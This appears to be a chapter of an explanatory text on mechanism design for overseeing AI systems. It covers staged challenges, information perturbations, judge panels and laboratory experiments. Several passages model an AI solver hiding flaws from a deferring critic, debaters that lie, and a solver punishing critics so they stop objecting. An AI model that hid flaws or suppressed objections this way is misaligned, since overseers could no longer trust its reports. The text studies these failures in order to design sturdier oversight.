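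Suppose that 20% of systems are flawed and that checking one costs a judge 1. The overseer blocks a system only if both judges report "flawed". They earn 2 each if both report "sound", 14 each if both report "flawed", and nothing if they disagree. If Sam checks and tells the truth, Ruth's average payoffs are:

| What Ruth does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Checks and tells the truth | $0.8\times2+0.2\times14-1=3.4$ |
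| Always reports "flawed" without checking | $0.2\times14=2.8$ |
| Always reports "sound" without checking | $0.8\times2=1.6$ |

Suppose Sam might not bother to check, and would then report "sound". Ruth should still check if she is at least 44% sure that he checks. With a fixed reward of 10 for any agreement, she would have to be 75% sure. Raising the fixed reward lowers this threshold toward one half but never below it, so doubt about a biased judge could still spread. A threshold of 44% is low enough to prevent that if the judges' beliefs come from a common prior.

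This scheme needs a default verdict for when the judges disagree. If the overseer knows an upper limit on the cost of checking, she can choose the default and adjust the rewards to suit it. She can then block every system the judges disagree about, which seems safer. If the cost could be arbitrarily high, the proof requires the default to be the verdict for the most likely state, so when most systems are sound, she has to release the systems the judges disagree about.

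If the cost of checking has no upper limit, the judges also need a third possible report. A judge that wants every system blocked and finds checking too expensive might always report "flawed", which could restart the spread of doubt. Pei and Strulovici let this judge report "flawed, unchecked" instead, which has the same effect on the verdict as "flawed". Suppose two reports of "flawed" pay 19, two of "sound" pay 8, and "flawed, unchecked" pays 5 whenever the other judge reports "sound" or "flawed, unchecked". If the other judge is honest, the biased judge expects to earn $0.8\times5=4$ by admitting that it hasn't checked and only $0.2\times19=3.8$ by pretending that it has. Honest judges can then trust that an ordinary report of "flawed" comes from a judge that checked.

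The mechanism works only if the designer is nearly right about the agents. Pei and Strulovici allow small errors in what the agents observe, but each agent must be almost certain that the other has seen evidence pointing the same way. Judges who are right two thirds of the time don't meet that condition. The designer must also be right about the agents' aims and costs with probability close to 1. If there is a 5% chance that she is wrong, every finite mechanism has some set of aims and beliefs under which at least 5% of verdicts are wrong in one of the states.

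The guarantee also covers only one good equilibrium. If the agents don't care which verdict the overseer reaches, another equilibrium always exists in which nobody checks anything. In the example, if Ruth and Sam both always reported "flawed", they would earn 14 each, compared with 3.4 for honest work, and the overseer would block every system.

She could break this arrangement by including some systems whose condition she knows. Suppose these make up 5% of cases, the judges can't recognise them, and she pays the usual rewards for correct reports on them. To make Ruth prefer honest work when Sam always reports "flawed", the fine for calling one of these systems flawed when it is sound would have to be about 290, or twenty times the largest reward.

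## Staged challenges and how a small doubt undoes them

Judges on a panel usually report at the same time. An overseer can instead let one agent make a claim, let another challenge it, and fine whoever turns out to be wrong. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) showed that staged challenges can implement almost any decision rule if the agents all know the state, including rules that are not Maskin monotonic. About two decades later, other economists found that the challenges stop working as intended when the agents are very slightly unsure of the state, even if it remains common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1.

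### What the extra stages do

When everyone moves at once, a bad equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Subgame perfection rules this out only if the game has a later stage at which the agent would have to act on the threat. Moore and Repullo add such stages. In their simplest design, the game runs as follows:

1. The first agent announces the state.
2. The second agent either agrees, in which case the designer applies the rule to the announced state, or challenges.
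3. After a challenge, the first agent chooses between two outcomes, $x$ and $y$.

The designer picks the two outcomes so that the first agent prefers $x$ if the announcement was true and $y$ if it was false. She also makes sure that the second agent gains from a challenge that ends in $y$ and loses from one that ends in $x$. The second agent therefore challenges only lies, and the first agent, expecting this, tells the truth. The designer learns the state, which she never observes, from a choice that the first agent would make differently in different states.

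This works for any rule if there are at least three agents and the designer can move money, or something like it, between them. With two agents, she must also be able to destroy some of the money so that she can punish both at once. Moore and Repullo need at most three stages in these settings. Their general mechanisms, like Maskin's, rely on a contest to name the largest whole number. Where money is available, they offer a much simpler mechanism in which the agents take turns, and which requires only that each agent's preferences are known to one other agent.

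"Almost any rule" excludes a case that is important for oversight, a debater who cares only about winning. The third step can't by itself extract the truth from such a debater, because it works only if the truth affects how the first agent ranks some pair of outcomes.

### A buyer, a seller and a second offer

The best-known illustration comes from Oliver Hart and John Moore, and Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, use it to test the whole approach. A seller has one item, which is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both of them know which, but no court can find out. They want a contract under which the buyer always gets the item and pays exactly what it is worth to him. The rule isn't monotonic, because buying at 10 doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when the value rises to 14, yet the price has to change. The contract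 has three stages:

1. The buyer says "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, and he pays 10. Otherwise she challenges him.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the item for 6. If he buys, the seller receives the 6 and also his fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 herself, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

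The table gives the buyer's payoff first. It counts the seller's half chance of keeping the item at half the item's value.

| What happens | Value 14 | Value 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer says "high" | $0,\ 14$ | $-4,\ 14$ |
| He says "low", and the seller accepts | $4,\ 10$ | $0,\ 10$ |
| He says "low", she challenges, and he buys at 6 | $-1,\ 15$ | $-5,\ 15$ |
| He says "low", she challenges, and he refuses | $-2,\ -2$ | $-4,\ -4$ |

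The buyer has already paid his fine when he considers the second offer. If the item is worth $v$ to him, buying gives him $v-6$ and refusing gives him $v/2$, so he buys only if $v$ is above 12. He therefore buys when $v$ is 14 and refuses when it is 10, which is the test the designer needs.

Backward induction shows that the buyer tells the truth in the only subgame-perfect outcome, whether the value is 14 or 10. If the value is 14 and he says "low", the seller knows that he will take the second offer. She gets 15 from challenging and 10 from accepting, so she challenges. He ends up with −1, when the truth would have given him 0. If the value is 10 and he says "low", she knows that he would refuse the second offer. Challenging would leave her with −4 instead of 10, so she accepts. He pays 10 and ends up with 0, whereas saying "high" would have left him with −4.

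There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer plans to refuse any second offer. When the value is 14 this refusal is an empty threat, because it would cost him 1 to carry it out. Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium as long as both players know the value. (People are less reliable than the theory. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, observed many lies in the laboratory even when both sides knew the value perfectly.)

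### One wrong signal in a hundred

Suppose that the players no longer see the value itself. Each gets a private signal, high or low, that is almost always right. The seller's signal is wrong with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ and the buyer's with a probability of only $\varepsilon^2$, so he is much the better informed of the two. With both values equally likely and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probabilities are:

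| | Both signals high | Only the buyer's high | Only the seller's high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 14 | 0.49495 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Value 10 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.49495 |

Assume for the moment that the buyer always reports his signal truthfully, and take a seller whose own signal is high. Before he speaks, she is 99% sure that the item is worth 14. Then he says "low". Since she trusts him, she infers that his signal was low, and she now has to weigh two explanations for the disagreement. Either her signal was wrong, which is fairly rare, or his was, which is far rarer. The probability that the value is low is

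$$\frac{0.005}{0.005+0.000025}\approx 0.995.$$

A buyer with a low signal doesn't challenge, because after a challenge she would refuse the second offer and end up with about −4 instead of 10.

The buyer can work this out as well. When his signal is high, he can say "low", pay 10 for an item that is almost certainly worth 14 and keep the difference of 4. So he lies, which contradicts the assumption that he always tells the truth, and therefore no truthful equilibrium exists.

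Better signals don't help. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the seller's signal is almost never wrong, but the buyer's is even more reliable. If a buyer she trusts says "low", she puts the probability of a low value at 0.9999995 and gives way even more readily.

### A little lying and a lot of challenging

Aghion and colleagues show that randomising can't restore truthful play, even if the probability of lying shrinks to zero as the signals improve. Suppose both players behaved almost exactly as they do under common knowledge. A buyer with a high signal would expect a challenge if he lied, so he would expect about −1 from lying and about 0 from telling the truth. With a low signal, he would expect about −4 from lying and about 0 from telling the truth. He would strictly prefer the truth in both cases, so he would never randomise, and a seller who faces a buyer who always tells the truth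 stops challenging.

This result concerns how the players behave, whereas a designer mostly cares about the price. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, prove that an equilibrium with nearly the right prices does survive in this example. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it works like this:

- A buyer with a low signal always says "low". A buyer with a high signal lies about 2.8% of the time.
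- A seller with a low signal never challenges. A seller with a high signal challenges about 81% of the time when she hears "low".

The seller gains 5 from challenging a lie and loses 14 from challenging the truth, so she needs to be 14/19, or about 74%, sure that the buyer is lying. A lying rate of 2.8% makes her exactly that sure. The buyer gains 4 from a lie that she lets pass and loses 1 from one that she challenges, so he is indifferent when the chance of a challenge is 80%. (The seller has to challenge slightly more often than that when her signal is high, because in 1% of cases it is wrongly low.)

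A buyer with a high signal then pays 14 about 97% of the time, and one with a low signal pays 10 about 99% of the time. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both figures approach 100%, so prices approach those of the original game. But the seller's rate of challenging stays at about four in five, whereas under common knowledge she would challenge every lie.

### An equilibrium in which the buyer always lies

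The problem is worse for an overseer who wants every equilibrium to give the right outcome. Aghion and colleagues change the pattern of errors so that when the signals disagree, the low one is nearly always right. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and equal priors, if the value is 10, each player has a 0.5% chance of being the only one to get a mistaken high signal. If the value is 14, both signals are high 99.99% of the time.

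The mechanism now has an equilibrium in which the buyer says "low" whatever his signal, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the second offer if she challenged. In this equilibrium, high-value items always sell for 10.

These are the strategies that subgame perfection ruled out under common knowledge, because a buyer who knows that the item is worth 14 has no good reason to refuse it at 6. A buyer with a high signal who is very slightly unsure of the value can have a good reason. He didn't expect a challenge, so he may suppose that a seller with a low signal made it by mistake. In that case the signals disagree, the value is low with a probability of about 99.3%, and refusing is the better choice. The seller expects him to refuse. She would get −2 at best from a challenge and gets 10 from silence, so she keeps quiet even when she is nearly certain that he is lying.

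Economists call this a sequential equilibrium. Each player's move must be the best one at every point given that player's beliefs, and beliefs about unexpected moves must be ones that could arise if players occasionally made mistakes. The buyer's belief meets this standard, but it is strange, because a seller with a low signal has slightly more to lose from a rejected challenge than one with a high signal and so seems less likely to make one. Aghion and colleagues checked whether forward induction, a standard test for far-fetched beliefs, would exclude the equilibrium. It doesn't, because a seller could sensibly challenge in the hope that the buyer will take the second offer.

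### From one contract to all staged mechanisms

The two signal tables are examples of information perturbations, which are small changes in what the agents know about the true state that leave their payoffs in each state the same. The agents in both tables have no preference for honesty or for refusing offers. Aghion and colleagues prove several general results about such perturbations.

The first results concern the simple Moore-Repullo mechanism, with two agents, money and finitely many states. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent could gain by lying when the designer asks everyone for their preferences and applies the rule. If the rule isn't strategy-proof, there are arbitrarily small perturbations under which the mechanism has no equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without randomising) where each agent reports its own preferences truthfully.

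If the designer also wants the second agent's response to be truthful, the mechanism fails for every rule, strategy-proof or not. Some arbitrarily small perturbation has no sequential equilibria, pure or mixed, that approach truth-telling by both agents at every stage. A second agent who trusts the first does best to repeat what the first has said, even when its own signal points the other way, so the designer learns nothing new from its agreement.

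The broader theorem covers any mechanism with finitely many stages and messages in which every agent sees all earlier moves. If such a mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small perturbation gives it a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome in at least one state. An extension covers some mechanisms with infinitely many messages. The proof follows the same course as the buyer's refusal:

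1. Because the rule isn't monotonic, Maskin's argument applies: some strategies that give the right outcome in one state, $\theta'$, are also a Nash equilibrium in another, $\theta''$, where their outcome is wrong.
2. The mechanism works under common knowledge, so this equilibrium can't be subgame perfect in $\theta''$. It must rest on an empty threat.
3. Add a tiny chance of misleading signals. An agent in $\theta''$ who sees an unexpected move can now conclude that the state is $\theta'$, where carrying out the threat makes sense. The threat is no longer empty, and the bad equilibrium becomes a sequential one.

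*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of six decades of research, describes this as the main negative result on implementation from its period. Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009) had proved an early version in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information: The Case of Subgame Perfection*. They concluded that a designer who insists on robustness may gain little from adding stages. They also explained why their result doesn't contradict an older theorem that sequential equilibria change only gradually as probabilities change. That theorem requires every combination of state and signals to have some chance of occurring. Under common knowledge, mismatched signals have zero probability, so raising it to even one in a million can change the equilibria abruptly.

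The theorem is consistent with the good outcome surviving. Takahashi and Tercieux show that their result for the buyer and seller extends to many other staged mechanisms. If the agents move one at a time and no agent is indifferent between any two final outcomes, an equilibrium with almost the right outcomes survives every sufficiently small perturbation. Staged challenges therefore often leave some equilibrium with true verdicts, which is the weaker test for an oversight scheme, but for non-monotonic rules they fail the stronger test that no equilibrium gives false verdicts.

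As with Chung and Ely's theorem, the failure depends on agents being unsure of their own preferences. In the bad equilibrium, the buyer learns from the seller's challenge how much he himself wants the item. Eccles and Wegner (2016) point out in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* that the general failure relies on this kind of learning from other agents' moves.

### Nearly certain until somebody speaks

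In the electronic mail game, players who have exchanged dozens of messages still don't have common *p*-belief in the state for any $p$ above about one half. The buyer and seller are much closer to common knowledge. In the first signal table, when the value is 14 and both signals are high, each player gives this exact combination a probability of $0.49495/0.5$, or 0.9899, so the high value is common 0.9899-belief. When both signals are low, the same holds for the low value. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this probability approaches 1.

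Monderer and Samet's theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only strict equilibria and the truthful one isn't strict. The seller's plan to challenge lies is the only thing that keeps the buyer honest, but if the buyer never lies, the seller never carries out that plan and could drop it without lowering her payoff.

Common *p*-belief describes what the players think before the first move, when a seller with a high signal thinks there is only a 1% chance that the buyer's signal is low. Once a buyer she trusts has said "low", she has to decide what to do in the case she had almost ruled out. The buyer's announcement in the staged contract therefore turns a tiny doubt into a large one, whereas in the mail game the doubt is large from the start at some level of the players' beliefs about each other.

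Having the seller decide before the buyer speaks, for instance by putting her challenge in a sealed envelope, wouldn't change what she should do. The envelope matters only if he says "low", so if she trusts him she should still leave it empty. But when she seals it, a mistaken challenge carries only a 1% chance of losing 14, an average loss of 0.14, which a seller who doesn't reason very carefully might overlook. The same inference applies when they take turns, but it is harder to miss.

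### The critic who defers

A solver and a critic can be in much the same position. In an example with invented numbers, Alice writes programs, half of which have a serious flaw, and she knows which ones. If she admits to a flaw, she has to do more work. Bob is a weaker model whose check gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, whether the program is flawed or sound. When Alice says a program is sound, Bob can object, and an audit then determines who is right. He earns 1 if there is a flaw and is fined 3 if there isn't, so he should object only if he is at least 75% sure the program is flawed.

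When Bob's check reports a flaw, he is 99% sure of it, until Alice says that the program is sound. If he thinks she is always honest, he must conclude that his check has failed, and he says nothing. She can then lie safely. The two settle into an equilibrium in which she lies just often enough to make him indifferent. If Bob's error rate is $e$ and his fine is $F$ times his reward, the share of flaws that she hides is

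$$\lambda=\frac{F\,e}{1-e}.$$

| How often Bob's check is wrong | Flaws Alice hides, with a fine of 3 | Flaws Alice hides, with a fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% | 11% |
| 20% | 75% | 25% |

A fine meant to stop frivolous objections therefore protects a dishonest solver, especially when the critic is weak. Punishing Alice more severely doesn't reduce her lying in this equilibrium. Suppose she gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 4 from a detected one. She is indifferent between lying and not lying when Bob objects to 20% of her lies. If the penalty rises to 9, he needs to object to only 10% of them, and she hides as many flaws as before.

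Bob's deference also does harm when Alice never lies but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she makes them as often as he does, and their mistakes are independent. When she says "sound" and his check indicates a flaw, the chance of a flaw is one half. With a fine of 3 he still says nothing, so her mistakes go unchallenged too.

Language models do give way to one another, though the available experiments concern group discussions, not fines for false challenges. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examined how often models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after reading other models' reasoning. Promising a reward for correctness in the prompt didn't seem to reduce these switches. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that overly agreeable models ended disagreements before the group reached a correct conclusion, and that the groups were less accurate than a single model.

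*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this habit largely to training on human feedback, which discourages confrontational answers. The paper also cites work in which debate lowered accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Bob stays silent in the example for a different reason: he has grounds to trust the solver and correctly calculates that he should not object. A critic who also had the habit might stay silent even when the calculation favoured objecting, and the table would then understate how much Alice can hide.

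### When the judge can check

The audit rules out the equilibrium found in the buyer and seller's case, where the first agent always lies and nobody challenges. Suppose Alice calls every program sound. When Bob's check reports a flaw, he learns nothing from her claim, so he remains 99% sure that the program is flawed. He objects, the audit finds the flaw, and she pays the penalty. A small amount of lying remains, but it shrinks steadily to zero as Bob's check improves.

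In the buyer's contract, no court can inspect the item, so the buyer's own reaction to the second offer decides whether the seller's challenge succeeds. His beliefs can therefore defeat a justified challenge. An overseer is in the court's position if she settles an objection by asking the solver whether it stands by its answer. If Bob expects Alice to stand by her answer, and expects to be fined when she does, he has no reason to object, however sure he is that she is wrong. The overseer can avoid this problem by running the program, looking up the quotation or testing the disputed number herself.

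*Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes a mechanism in which an overseer pays two agents to run the same long program. If their results differ, she traces the disagreement to a single step and carries out only that step herself. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy in this mechanism, or even a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For example, if both agents had somehow agreed on a false intermediate value, each would do best to continue the calculation from that value instead of the true one. But rational agents never reach that point, and every equilibrium gives the correct final result. An overseer who can check one step therefore doesn't need the subgame perfection that Moore and Repullo rely on.

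Bob's evidence matters as much as the judge's ability to check it. He defers because he has only the result of an unreliable check, which Alice's confidence can outweigh. If he has found the line that leaks passwords and can see that it does, her confidence gives him no reason to doubt it. In the formula, $e$ is then zero, and so is the share of such flaws that she can hide. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses challenges of this kind in a mechanism that pays agents for challenges their evidence supports and charges the first agent one dollar for every valid challenge to its claim.

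Many of the objections that overseers most need to hear are less clear-cut. A critic may suspect that a study's control group is badly chosen, or that a proof skips a case, but be unable to show it. The judge may be able to settle the point only by asking the solver to explain. A critic who has only a suspicion, risks a fine and must contradict a confident solver has the same reasons to keep quiet as the seller.

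## Repairs for sequential schemes and what experiments found

Staged challenges go wrong when the second player learns too much from what the first one says. Taking turns is still useful because it limits how deeply the players have to reason about one another. Economists have looked for ways to keep this advantage without the harm, and some have tested staged contracts on people.

### How many levels of belief a turn requires

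In Rubinstein's game, no finite number of levels of knowledge was enough for the players to choose B. A game with public moves and a fixed last round requires much less. The last player only has to compare its own payoffs. The player before it has to predict that player's choice, and the player before that has to predict the prediction. In a game of $n$ rounds, the first player therefore needs at most $n-1$ levels of belief about the others.

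The buyer's contract has three rounds. When both players know that the item is worth 14, they need to believe the following:

| Stage | Who moves | What the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Buyer | He knows that the item is worth more than 12 to him |
| 2 | Seller | She is at least 71% sure that he will take the second offer |
| 1 | Buyer | He is at least 80% sure that she will challenge a lie |

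The 71% comes from the seller's payoffs, which are 15 or −2 for challenging and 10 for staying silent. At 80%, the buyer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. So the contract can still work despite a fair amount of doubt about whether the other player is rational, even though a tiny doubt about the item's value disrupts it.

The last round has to be fixed in advance. If an overseer can always allow one more rebuttal, no debater knows which move is the last, so none can reason backwards from it.

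The limit on levels also assumes that everybody knows the state. If the players have private evidence, each move reveals some of it, and the next player must interpret that move. How the seller interprets "low" depends on how often she thinks the buyer lies. That depends on whether she thinks he expects a challenge, and his expectation depends on how he thinks she will interpret "low". This reasoning is circular, so the number of rounds no longer limits its levels.

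Extra rounds cause problems even without private evidence. In their laboratory study, Aghion and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which mechanisms with eight and twelve stages did worse than one with four, even though only the longer mechanisms gave people the right incentives.

### When each agent knows its own preferences

In a working paper for the Bank of England, Eccles and Wegner study the case where each player is certain of its own preferences and only slightly unsure of the other's. They prove that any rule that works in two stages under common knowledge still works here, in the sense that the outcome is exactly the intended one whenever both players' signals are correct and the doubt is small enough. The rule doesn't have to be Maskin monotonic.

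Their example is a firm that offers a worker a high or a low wage, which the worker accepts or declines. Some workers have a good alternative job and would decline the low wage. The firm should offer these workers the high wage and everyone else the low one. Suppose the two kinds of worker are equally common, the firm saves 1 by paying the low wage, and it loses 4 if a worker declines. If the firm has a signal that the worker has no good alternative, it should offer the low wage as long as the signal is right more than 80% of the time. The worker knows which job is better, so they learn nothing about that from the offer.

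Now suppose the firm knows how good the alternative is and the worker is only 99% sure. There is then a bad equilibrium in which the firm offers everybody the high wage. It won't offer less, because a worker who received an unexpected low offer would take it as a sign that the alternative job was good and would decline.

The proof starts with the second player, which moves last and knows its own preferences, so it chooses as it would under common knowledge. The first player can predict that choice almost perfectly, so its best move doesn't change either.

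A third stage can remove this protection. In another of Eccles and Wegner's examples, a worker can claim to be of the type that deserves the high wage. The firm either pays or challenges the claim, and a challenged worker chooses between two fallback outcomes in a way that reveals the worker's true type. If the firm believes that anyone who makes the claim is lying, it will challenge every claim, even one that its own signal supports. Workers who deserve the high wage then do better by not asking for it, and because nobody asks, the firm never finds out that it is wrong. This can happen even though every worker is certain of their own preferences, because the firm's decision depends on what the worker will do next, which gives the firm a reason to draw inferences from the claim. A two-stage scheme avoids this problem because nobody moves after the second player.

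Eccles and Wegner repair a similar example by letting the firm also challenge workers who don't make the claim. A small share of workers still lie, but the share shrinks to zero as the firm's signal improves.

An AI debater that wants only to win knows its own preferences best, but no staged test of those preferences can reveal the truth. Agents whose preferences depend on the truth are less likely to know their own preferences best, because another agent may know more about the truth. This applies to Ruth when she reviews a system's program and to Bob when he risks a fine for objecting to Alice's.

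Eccles and Wegner say that a second player who is slightly unsure of its own preferences is still safe if the first player knows much less about them. This condition is more likely to hold for facts about the agent itself, such as how much computation it would need for a check. If the two players are copies of one model, however, each may know the other's aims about as well as its own.

When more than two players each move once, the theorem also requires that early movers be unable to pass on information about the preferences of anyone who moves later. Open argument between debaters would often violate this condition.

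### Reporting at the same time

In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) propose two-stage mechanisms that begin with simultaneous reports. When the state is common knowledge, these mechanisms fully implement any decision rule. They rely on a weak assumption called initial rationalizability, which means that players start out rational, believe one another to be rational, and so on, but may believe anything after a surprise. The weakness of this assumption is useful because the bad equilibria of staged contracts depend on odd beliefs after a surprise.

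The following version of the buyer's contract illustrates the idea with invented rules. The buyer and seller both report "high" or "low" without hearing each other. If they agree, he pays the reported value. If they disagree, he pays a fine of 10 and can buy the item for 6, or refuse and let a coin toss decide who gets it. Buying supports a report of "high" and refusing supports "low". If his choice supports the seller's report, she receives his fine, and if not, she pays a fine of 10 herself. The buyer's payoff comes first:

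| Buyer reports | Seller reports | Value 14 | Value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | "High" | $0,\ 14$ | $-4,\ 14$ |
| "High" | "Low" | $-2,\ -4$ | $-5,\ 15$ |
| "Low" | "High" | $-2,\ 16$ | $-5,\ -5$ |
| "Low" | "Low" | $4,\ 10$ | $0,\ 10$ |

Whatever the buyer reports, the seller does better by telling the truth. The buyer then does better by telling the truth too.

Suppose the buyer knows the value but the seller's signal is wrong 1% of the time. Whatever the buyer does, the seller earns more on average by reporting her signal truthfully than by lying, at least 5.79 more if the signal is high and at least 0.81 more if it is low. So she reports truthfully, and the buyer has no reason to lie.

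Having both parties move at the same time wouldn't achieve this alone, because a challenge in a sealed envelope would matter only when the buyer said "low". Here her report also matters when he says "high", because a mismatch would then cost her 18, so the more she trusts him, the more reason she has to report a high signal.

The example relies on the buyer knowing the value. Suppose he is unsure, and that when his signal and the seller's disagree, the low one is nearly always right. A seller with a high signal could then report "low". The buyer would conclude that his own high signal was wrong and refuse the second offer. The seller would collect his fine of 10 and have a half chance of keeping an item worth 14, for an expected total of 17 instead of 14.

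Chen and colleagues show that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. But the general theorem about perturbations also applies to simultaneous-move mechanisms, so no finite mechanism for a non-monotonic rule is robust to every small perturbation. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* still lists simple, finite mechanisms for agents with incomplete information among the field's main unsolved problems.

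In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a simultaneous-report mechanism was good at getting people to tell the truth, with both complete and incomplete information. It did better than several earlier mechanisms on both honesty and efficiency. It could also lead both sides to invest efficiently when they had to invest before trading, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

An overseer could try the same change with Alice and Bob. Bob would submit the result of his check before seeing whether Alice calls her program sound. If they disagreed, there would be an audit, and whoever was wrong would be fined. Bob would then risk a fine if he suppressed a warning, since Alice might admit the flaw. He could still read the program, but he couldn't use her defence of it to find weak points, so the overseer would lose part of what makes debate useful.

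Trained AI systems may not reason through the stages of a mechanism. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) designs a mechanism for agents that learn by simple rules, such as shifting toward actions that would have done better in the past. The mechanism has only one correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices may depend on shared signals. It produced the desired outcome in a simulated trade between a buyer and a seller who learned this way. This kind of learning seems closer to how developers train debaters than the backward reasoning assumed in proofs, but the evidence comes from one simulated setting.

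### Buyers who expected punishment for honesty

Aghion and colleagues tested a staged contract in a laboratory with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each buyer received a container worth 70 or 20 units of experimental money, with ten units worth one Australian dollar. The buyer announced its value and paid half that amount unless the seller challenged him. If challenged, he paid a fine of 25 and could buy the container at a new price, which was 25 if he had announced 20 and 75 if he had announced 70. If he refused, nobody got the container and the seller also paid a fine of 25.

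The players learned the value from coloured balls drawn from the container. Under perfect information, all the balls in the valuable container were red and all those in the other were blue. In the noisy versions, 5% or 10% of the balls had the wrong colour. Everyone played ten rounds with perfect information and ten with noise, and met the same partner at most once in each set.

| Wrong signals | Buyers with a high signal who said "low" | Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" |
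|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

Even with perfect information, buyers lied in almost a third of cases, although the theory predicts no lies. Sellers challenged most of these lies, and over 90% of the liars they challenged took the second offer, as they should. So people could reason backwards over the last two stages, and the scheme failed at the first.

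To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions with 90 people and rewarded the buyers for accurately predicting the sellers' behaviour. An honest buyer with the valuable container earned 35 if the seller accepted his report and lost 25 if she challenged it. A buyer who lied earned 60 if the seller accepted and 20 if she challenged. The last two rows follow from these payoffs.

| | What sellers did | What buyers expected on average |
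|---|---|---|
| Challenges after an honest "high" | 9.1% | 30.4% |
| Challenges after a lie | 85.0% | 58.7% |
| Average payoff from honesty | 29.5 | 16.8 |
| Average payoff from lying | 26.0 | 36.5 |

Honesty paid slightly more than lying, but the average buyer believed that lying paid more than twice as much. Of the honest reports, 73% came from buyers whose own predictions implied that a lie would have earned them more. Much of the honesty therefore came from the buyers' dislike of lying rather than from the contract. An overseer who saw a similar scheme working might wrongly credit the incentives and then use the scheme on agents that don't dislike lying.

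The mistaken beliefs also lasted. About 27% of the buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they told 64% of all the lies. A buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat an honest report. An AI debater that stops trying honest answers early in training could get stuck in the same way.

With noise, lying increased and didn't decline with experience. A noise level of only 1% produced about as many lies as 5%, which fits the theoretical result that tiny doubts matter. But the sellers mostly didn't defer to the buyers. Both signals were equally reliable, so a seller had less reason to defer than in the example where the buyer was much better informed. Sellers challenged often enough that lying was still unprofitable. Buyers lied more partly because they expected to get away with it more often, and partly because they were even more afraid of being challenged after telling the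 truth than without noise.

Aghion and colleagues greatly reduced lying by removing the seller's right to challenge a report of "high", a right that rational sellers would never use. Among people who had already played ten rounds of the version that allowed these challenges, lying fell to 7.1% with perfect information and 27.0% with 10% noise. The equivalent rule in an oversight scheme would be that a solver can't be challenged for admitting a flaw. The repair works only where one side's preferences depend on the state, or where both sides' preferences always change together.

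### Fines that provoke retaliation

Aghion and colleagues chose payoffs that made revenge expensive. Revenge was cheap and did much more damage in earlier experiments by Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), reported in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*. They studied a contract in which the seller could first make an effort to raise the value of the goods. The buyer then announced the value, and the seller could challenge him as before.

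Most buyers understated the value by a small amount. Sellers rarely challenged these small lies because they expected buyers to refuse the second offer out of anger. Buyers did refuse 80% of second offers, although accepting would have earned them more, and both sides then paid large fines. Most pairs opted out of the contract when they could.

Fehr and colleagues' online appendix (2021) contains a model of this behaviour. Let $\psi$ be the most that a fully aggrieved buyer would pay to make the seller lose 1. He refuses a second offer at price $\hat p$ for goods worth $v$ if

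$$\psi>\frac{v-\hat p}{\hat p+F_B+F_S},$$

where $F_B$ and $F_S$ are the buyer's and seller's fines. The top of the fraction is what refusing costs him, and the bottom is what it costs her. In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, the fraction for a liar was $45/75$, so revenge cost him 60 cents for each dollar she lost. Estimates from Fehr and colleagues' data suggest that people will pay between 17 and 46 cents. Now suppose that goods are worth 110, the buyer says 100, the second offer is at 105 and both fines are 50. The fraction is $5/205$, so revenge costs him less than three cents per dollar. Small lies are therefore the hardest to challenge.

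Changing the payoffs didn't solve the problem. When buyers had a stronger incentive to be honest, they told fewer small lies, but only 35% of pairs kept the contract. With much smaller fines, buyers still refused 65% of second offers after small lies, and they told the truth only 34.5% of the time. Some reported the lowest possible value because they expected a challenge even if they were honest, and a low report at least got them a cheap second offer.

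Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report a new design that achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. It uses the seller's desire for revenge by making her feel aggrieved in exactly the cases where she should challenge.

Although AI agents trained only on their rewards might have no desire for revenge, a solver that meets the same critic repeatedly could learn that punishing the critic for objecting leads to fewer objections later. The critic would then have the same reason as these sellers to let small errors pass. An overseer can weaken the solver's incentive to punish by changing the pairs often, and she can remove its opportunity to do so by deciding for herself whether an objection is valid.

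### Exchanging estimates until they agree

An overseer could have her agents exchange estimates until they agree, instead of fining those who disagree. By Aumann's theorem, agents with a common prior cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such agents can reach this common knowledge by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. If there are finitely many possible states, they agree after finitely many rounds.

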